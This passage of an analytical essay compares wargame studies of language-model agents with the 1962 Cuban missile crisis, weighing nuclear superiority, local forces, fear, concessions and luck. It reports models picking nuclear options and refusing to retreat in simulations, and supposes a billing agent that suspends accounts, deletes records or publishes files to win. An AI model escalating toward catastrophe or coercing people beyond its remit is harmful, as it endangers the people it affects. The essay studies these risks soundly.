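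These rates look much lower than 95%, but they are for single answers rather than whole games. If a model has an 8% chance of picking a nuclear option on each of fifteen independent turns, the chance that it does so at least once is 71%. At 23% per turn, the chance is 98%. This does not show that the two studies agree, because they asked different questions and the turns of a real game are not independent. It does show that a model that is restrained in most of its answers can still pick a nuclear option in most of its games.

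The models were also inconsistent. When Scale AI asked each question about escalation five times, the answers were identical for only 43% of questions on average. Advice to North Korea included a nuclear option 31% of the time, and advice to the United States 10%. Wording that pushed the models towards a strike made much less difference. It never moved the rate by more than roughly 8 points, and for five of the eight models the shift was too small to rule out chance. Payne's deadlines seem to have had a far larger effect, perhaps because they changed the rules of the game and not just the wording of a question.

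### Greenland and a replay of 1962

Only two of these simulations used real disputes. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 completed games about the dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt suggested that the United States might use coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to nearly its usual level.

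The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of games, and only three of the eight models ever achieved this. The figure excludes any peaceful outcome in which Greenland stayed Danish, so it doesn't measure how often the models settled their differences. The most successful model, DeepSeek V3.2, acquired Greenland by dealing with Denmark alone. Kennedy and Khrushchev similarly left Turkey and Cuba out of their negotiations, and Castro then blocked the inspections.

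*From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the missile crisis itself. Two agents, one for each superpower, went through the thirteen days and reached a "peaceful resolution, but tense relations". Another model scored the agents' actions 72.5 out of 100 for similarity to the historical ones, and a standard program for comparing the meaning of sentences scored them 53.5.

This is weak evidence of whether models would find a settlement by themselves. A supervising agent watched for departures from a prepared storyline and introduced events to correct them, and the models had presumably read about how the crisis ended. The scoring also rewarded some errors, because in the historical record that Guo and colleagues used, Soviet ships turn back at the quarantine line and Kennedy ignores the second letter, and neither happened.

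When Guo and colleagues made their Kennedy agent consistently hardline, small clashes broke out on 23 and 24 October and the simulation ended in limited conflict. The similarity score fell only from 72.5 to 66.3. Because a peaceful settlement and an armed clash between nuclear powers scored almost the same, the measure is not much use for judging how well agents handle a crisis.

### The ways out that the games left out

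The 1962 settlement relied on private talks, joint terms, suggestions from a third party and time to consult. The table compares the simulations on the two of these that are easiest to check.

| Simulation | Could the two sides agree on terms? | Could a third party help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear game with a 30-option ladder | No, each chose its actions alone | No, only two states |
| Border dispute between Red and Blue | Yes, if they wrote it into their moves | No third state |
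| Launch decision in four languages | No, one side made one decision | No |
| Questions about nuclear policy | No, nobody was on the other side | No |
| Greenland | Yes, peaceful outcomes were possible | Yes, NATO and Canada had roles, and players could appeal to institutions |
| Replay of the missile crisis | Only within the storyline | No, only two states |

The models on the 30-option ladder had no private channel either, so neither could have made a secret promise like the one about Turkey. Each could consult only its own reasoning. Payne points out that they produced about three times as many words as the recorded meetings of ExComm. But ExComm's members disagreed with each other, and they argued for several days before moving from an air strike to the quarantine.

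Adding an option to settle would not be enough, because in that game one side's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing −1, as in the game of Chicken, and a losing state has a 20% chance of recovering if it keeps escalating. It can expect −0.6 by escalating and −1 by giving up, so it escalates. Its opponent expects 0.6. Any compromise that is better than continuing for one side is worse for the other, so the bargaining range is empty.

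Now suppose that continuing also carries a 5% risk of a total war that both sides lose. The losing state can expect

$$0.95 \times (-0.6) - 0.05 \times 10 = -1.07$$

and its opponent 0.07. Even giving up is now slightly better for the losing state than going on, and both prefer any compromise that gives the opponent between 0.07 and 1. In Payne's rules, mutual destruction happens only if both sides choose strategic nuclear war on the same turn, and a side that launches alone can win. A model that played for the score therefore had little reason to fear the shared disaster that drove Kennedy and Khrushchev to settle.

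The tournament shows that models will not retreat when the score punishes retreat and no bargain is on offer, but not that they would refuse a fair settlement or care about anything like saving face. Scale AI advises researchers to check whether their multiple-choice tests leave out answers that models would give. Nobody seems to have checked this for concessions in a nuclear crisis game. No published study appears to combine private messages, joint terms, a mediator and someone to consult. The board game Diplomacy comes closest on private talks, though a war in it does not destroy both sides. In 2022 researchers at Meta built a system that negotiated with human players by private message and scored more than twice their average in an online league.

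A direct test would change Payne's game so that everyone loses in a total war, then add the missing options one at a time and run at least thirty games of each version. If models still refused every settlement, that would be much stronger evidence for his first explanation, that training teaches them to escalate but not to give in. If they began to settle as soon as they could, the game's design would be the main reason they hadn't settled before.

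The result as it stands would still matter to anyone who gives a real agent similar conditions, with an order to win, a deadline and a ladder of options that includes no concessions. For example, a supplier might tell its billing agent to recover the full 60,000 dollars by Friday, and let it send warnings, suspend accounts, delete records or publish files, but not accept less.

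## What settled the crisis, and how much one case can show

The agents in the simulations had few of the options that Kennedy and Khrushchev had, so the case for copying the two leaders' methods still rests mainly on 1962. That case depends on those methods having ended the crisis, but historians and strategists have also credited American nuclear superiority, American strength in the Caribbean, fear and luck.

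### The nuclear balance

The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in October 1962. The table combines figures from Norris and from Bernstein (2012), in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear weapons | About 26,400 | About 3,300 |
| Weapons for a first salvo at the other's homeland | 3,000–3,500 | About 250 |
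| Intercontinental missiles | About 177 | 20–44 |
| Weapons for a nuclear war confined to Europe | About 500 | Slightly more |

Washington's estimate of about 75 Soviet intercontinental missiles was too high, but Moscow knew it was behind. General Gribkov later said Khrushchev and his advisers thought the Americans led by about 17 to 1 in long-range weapons.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has made the best-known case that a lead in nuclear weapons wins crises. Suppose getting its way is worth 1 to each side, and a nuclear war would be a loss of 50 for the United States and 200 for the Soviet Union. The Americans can then accept a risk of war of up to 2%, and the Soviets only 0.5%, so the Soviets give up first as the risk rises. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Kroenig tested this idea on 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with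 the larger arsenal was more likely to win.

Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, replied in a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF that Kroenig had not overcome the long-standing argument that superiority matters little once each side can devastate the other. The example depends entirely on the gap between 50 and 200, but a president who thinks losing ten cities is about as bad as anything can be will not be bolder because the enemy would lose a hundred.

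Six former members of ExComm took Glaser's side long before this exchange. In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a joint statement for the crisis's twentieth anniversary, Rusk, McNamara and colleagues (1982) wrote that nuclear superiority was not a critical factor because a nuclear war would have been a catastrophe for both countries, and that "no one of us ever reviewed the nuclear balance for comfort." In *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas J. Schoenbaum*, Rusk (1985) recalled that Bundy took the lead in drafting the statement. The lesson suited Bundy and McNamara, who were then campaigning for NATO to rely less on nuclear weapons, but they did not invent it in 1982. According to Bernstein, the tapes show that Kennedy, McNamara and Bundy agreed during the crisis that the missiles in Cuba did not really increase the military threat to the United States.

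Other advisers disagreed with the six. Nitze had expected the Soviets to back down because the Americans were stronger in both nuclear and conventional forces. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reviewed the evidence in 1985, in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis*, and concluded that the nuclear balance mattered, though he thought this revealed little about what policy should be.

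Both sides may be right, because the six Kennedy advisers could speak only for Washington. They may have taken no comfort from the American nuclear lead while Khrushchev still worried about it. But he had worried about it in the spring too, and that was one of his reasons for sending the missiles, so the lead helped to start the crisis even if it also helped to end it.

Statistics have not settled the question. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, cite a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann in which nuclear states succeeded in 16% of their attempts to coerce non-nuclear opponents, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 33% of theirs. This seems to count against Kroenig's view, but nuclear states may make harder demands. Preble and Ruiz also object to treating crises as interchangeable data points, since each depended on particular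 people and mistakes. If they are right, neither Cuba alone nor Kroenig's 52 pairs can establish whether he is correct.

### The forces around Cuba

The six advisers thought conventional forces had "made the difference". The United States had the ships to enforce the quarantine and enough troops and aircraft nearby to invade. Khrushchev could not have defended Cuba without starting a war somewhere else.

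Berlin is the best test of this explanation because the Soviet Union had the stronger local forces there. Khrushchev demanded in 1958 and 1961 that the Western powers leave West Berlin, but they stayed. *Threading the Needle* (2025) compares these crises with Cuba and argues that local strength works only if the threatening state has a military option that can succeed while staying limited, and nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back. The United States met both conditions in 1962, but the Soviet Union met only the first over Berlin, so an American threat to escalate there was believable.

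*Threading the Needle* counts 13 demands in nuclear crises that relied at least partly on a threat of limited conventional victory, and only five worked. The paper's theory fits all the finished cases, but its author had to judge whether each state had a suitable option, and an option is easier to recognize as suitable after it has worked.

The explanation also leaves out Kennedy's concessions. American strength around Cuba explains why Khrushchev believed he might lose the missiles anyway, but not why Kennedy, despite that strength, promised not to invade and offered to remove missiles from Turkey.

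### Fear and concession

Fear of nuclear war can explain why the stronger side made concessions. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), a study that traces the reasoning of ExComm's main members, finds that the possibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was crucial to the American choice of policy. Norris points out that only six to eight of the missiles in Cuba were ready to fire on 28 October, but that a single one-megaton warhead on an American city would have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

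Bernstein's reading of the tapes gives a reason for doubt. He finds that nobody in ExComm dwelt on the chance of a catastrophic error, and that the group usually assumed it could manage the crisis. He also finds it hard to explain why Kennedy and his advisers so easily rejected trying secret diplomacy first. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, recommended this to Kennedy on 18 October because the United States could still use force if it failed, but hardly anyone took up the idea. Kennedy seems to have become more afraid as the crisis went on, which may be why he was more willing to bargain on 27 October than on the 18th.

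Fear also does not explain the terms, since two frightened leaders could have settled with the missiles still in Cuba. The concessions do explain them, and Khrushchev called the outcome a mutual concession. Kennedy drew a similar lesson in June 1963, when he said that nuclear powers must not make an opponent choose either "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war".

The six former advisers rejected the word "concession" for both American promises. They described the promise not to invade as a statement of what Washington already preferred. They also confirmed the private assurance about Turkey, but insisted that it was not a deal. Robert Kennedy's memoir had revealed the essence of that assurance in 1969, and a book by Schlesinger had given more detail in 1978. The advisers' objection is weak, because Khrushchev could still value a promise that was easy for Washington to make when he had no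 other assurance that Kennedy preferred not to invade. A better objection is that the promise about Turkey may have reached Moscow too late to matter, but this concerns only one of the two promises.

### Luck

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the first week, reviewed Robert Kennedy's memoir in *Esquire* in 1969 under the title "Homage to Plain Dumb Luck". He had wanted an air strike and thought the quarantine gave the Soviets time to finish the missiles. Acheson thought Kennedy was lucky that Khrushchev lost his nerve.

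Acheson's own plan depended more on luck. According to Norris, someone asked Acheson what the Soviets would do after an air strike. He said they would destroy the American missiles in Turkey, and NATO would then have to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what would happen after that, he said he hoped cooler heads would prevail.

Martin Sherwin's *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020) is about a different kind of luck. Sherwin thought that the world had survived accidents neither leader controlled, such as the near-use of a nuclear torpedo on B-59, rather than that Kennedy had got away with a weak policy. Morgan places the book in a long shift among historians, who once saw an American victory and now mostly see a dangerous draw that needed some good luck. McNamara's view also shifted. After a conference on the crisis he said, "We're damn lucky to be here," according to the Arms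 Control Association, and he came to believe that leaders cannot manage such crises and must avoid them.

Theodore Voorhees thinks both leaders had matters under control, and he is right that they passed up chances to escalate. Kennedy did not retaliate when a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, and Khrushchev did not challenge the quarantine. Glaeser, however, thinks Kennedy would more likely than not have ordered an invasion if Khrushchev had held out, because American voters expected their presidents to be hard on communists. But the reserve plan to trade missiles through the UN suggests Kennedy would at least have tried something else first.

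Luck explains why no accident started a war before Sunday, but not why Khrushchev accepted those terms. The explanations are more compatible than their supporters often suggest. American forces around Cuba and the fear of nuclear war made Khrushchev want a way out, the concessions gave him one he could accept, and luck kept the crisis from ending in war before he accepted the terms. America's nuclear lead may have added to his fear, but this is the least certain part of the explanation.

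### What a good outcome hides

Bundy said in the spring after the crisis that it had "extraordinary pedagogical importance", according to Commentary's *The Missiles of October* (1982). He did not yet know about the tactical warheads or the torpedo on B-59. An essay in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project says the crisis is probably the most cited and most mis-cited of historical analogies, and that its supposed lessons rarely include humility.

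We can learn little about a method from one success unless we also know how often the method failed. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed that four powers mediate between Austria-Hungary and Russia. The German emperor then suggested that Austria-Hungary stop at Belgrade and hold the city while it negotiated. As in 1962, there was a proposal from third parties and a plan for limited pressure, but Europe went to war within days. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, a measure it could have reversed at any time. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor before its reserves ran out.

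A peaceful ending is also weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose one theory holds that the methods of 1962 avoid war 99% of the time, and another that they avoid it 67% of the time, which matches Kennedy's lower guess of a one-in-three risk. Somebody who thinks the theories equally likely, and then learns that there was no war, should put the first theory at

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.67} \approx 60\%$$

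So one success raises confidence in the safer theory only from 50% to 60%. It would take eight successes in a row to reach 95%. If the second theory is right, there is less than a 2% chance that ten such crises would all end without war. Allison similarly warns that replaying the crisis again and again would make nuclear war almost certain.

But historians know more about 1962 than how it ended. The near-accidents are evidence against the safer theory. The tapes and the Presidium's notes also show what each leader knew and when, which can rule out some causes. For example, the sight of American destroyers did not turn back the ships carrying missiles. The record helps explain how a method can work, but it is poor evidence of how often it does.

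### From 1962 to AI agents

Spelled out, the inference from Kennedy and Khrushchev to AI agents has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Reversible pressure, private channels, face-saving terms, a secret promise and staged delivery caused the settlement of 1962.
2. They worked through features of the situation, such as the leaders' fear of dying in a war.
3. AI agents in a crisis share those features.
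4. Therefore the same means would settle a crisis between AI agents.

The first premise is too strong. The means contributed, but so did an invasion force in Florida and some luck. The second is plausible but hard to make precise, because all the features were present at once and a single case cannot show which method needed which feature. Glaeser raises a related problem, noting that for decades American leaders compared any communist advance to Hitler's gains at Munich and concluded that they must never negotiate. He argues that a comparison is useful only if it allows for changed circumstances, and that lessons are best drawn soon after an event, before the institutions involved have changed. AI agents differ from the Kremlin of 1962 much more than any later government does.

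The third premise has the most trouble. The table tests it on four features.

| Feature in 1962 | What it contributed | Do AI agents share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each leader could die in the war | A strong wish to settle | Only if their developers or principals give them an equivalent |
| One person could decide for each side | Promises that the other side could rely on | Partly, within the limits of their authority |
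| The leaders had days to think | A move from air strike to quarantine, and time for letters | No, unless somebody imposes a delay |
| Allies watched the terms | A need for secrecy and careful wording | Sometimes, through customers, insurers or partner states |

An AI agent with no stake in its own survival may have no reason to settle a crisis. Whoever it acts for may have a reason, but an agent running a patrol boat loses nothing itself if the boat is lost, and a copy of it can start work the next morning.

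Kennedy and Khrushchev could each settle the crisis, though neither decided alone. Kennedy overruled most of ExComm on Turkey, and the Presidium backed Khrushchev on both trades. Rusk and colleagues say that Kennedy promised nothing beyond his own powers, so he needed no vote in Congress to keep his word. An AI agent can do the same if it promises only what it controls. For example, a supplier's agent that can restore an account can safely promise to do so, but not that its firm won't sue.

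Time is the clearest difference between the 1962 crisis and one between AI agents. The six advisers thought a quick decision would have been much more dangerous, and they valued the first week, when the public did not know about the crisis. Norris adds that the crisis came early in the arms race, before the two sides' forces were so tightly linked that one side's alert could set off the other's. He thinks this probably helped avert war. Two agents that monitor and answer each other within seconds are closer to the linked forces of later decades than to the forces of 1962.

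Having no allies may make it easier for AI agents to settle a crisis. Kennedy kept his promise to remove missiles from Turkey secret largely because NATO would have objected. Two purchasing agents with no allies to placate can't use a secret promise this way, but they don't need one because they can put every term in the contract.

The argument therefore fails as a general claim. A narrower version can still be useful if it is made one device at a time, by identifying what each device relied on in 1962 and considering whether somebody could build that into the agents or their surroundings.

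Most comparisons of AI with 1962 made in 2025 and 2026 do not attempt this, because they are about rival states. They are about whether the United States and China could stumble into a confrontation over AI, or whether they need a scare before they will cooperate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws on the wider Cold War in the same way, and argues that states will threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance in AI. In such comparisons the bargainers are human leaders who could die in a war and have allies to consult. That makes the third premise much easier to accept, but the conclusions cannot support a claim about machines that bargain.

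They do help with the mixed case, in which two governments quarrel and each has put AI agents in charge of its boats. The ministers are then in the position of Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the agents are closer to Pliev's deputies or the captain of B-59, who held the weapons and had to guess what the other side meant.
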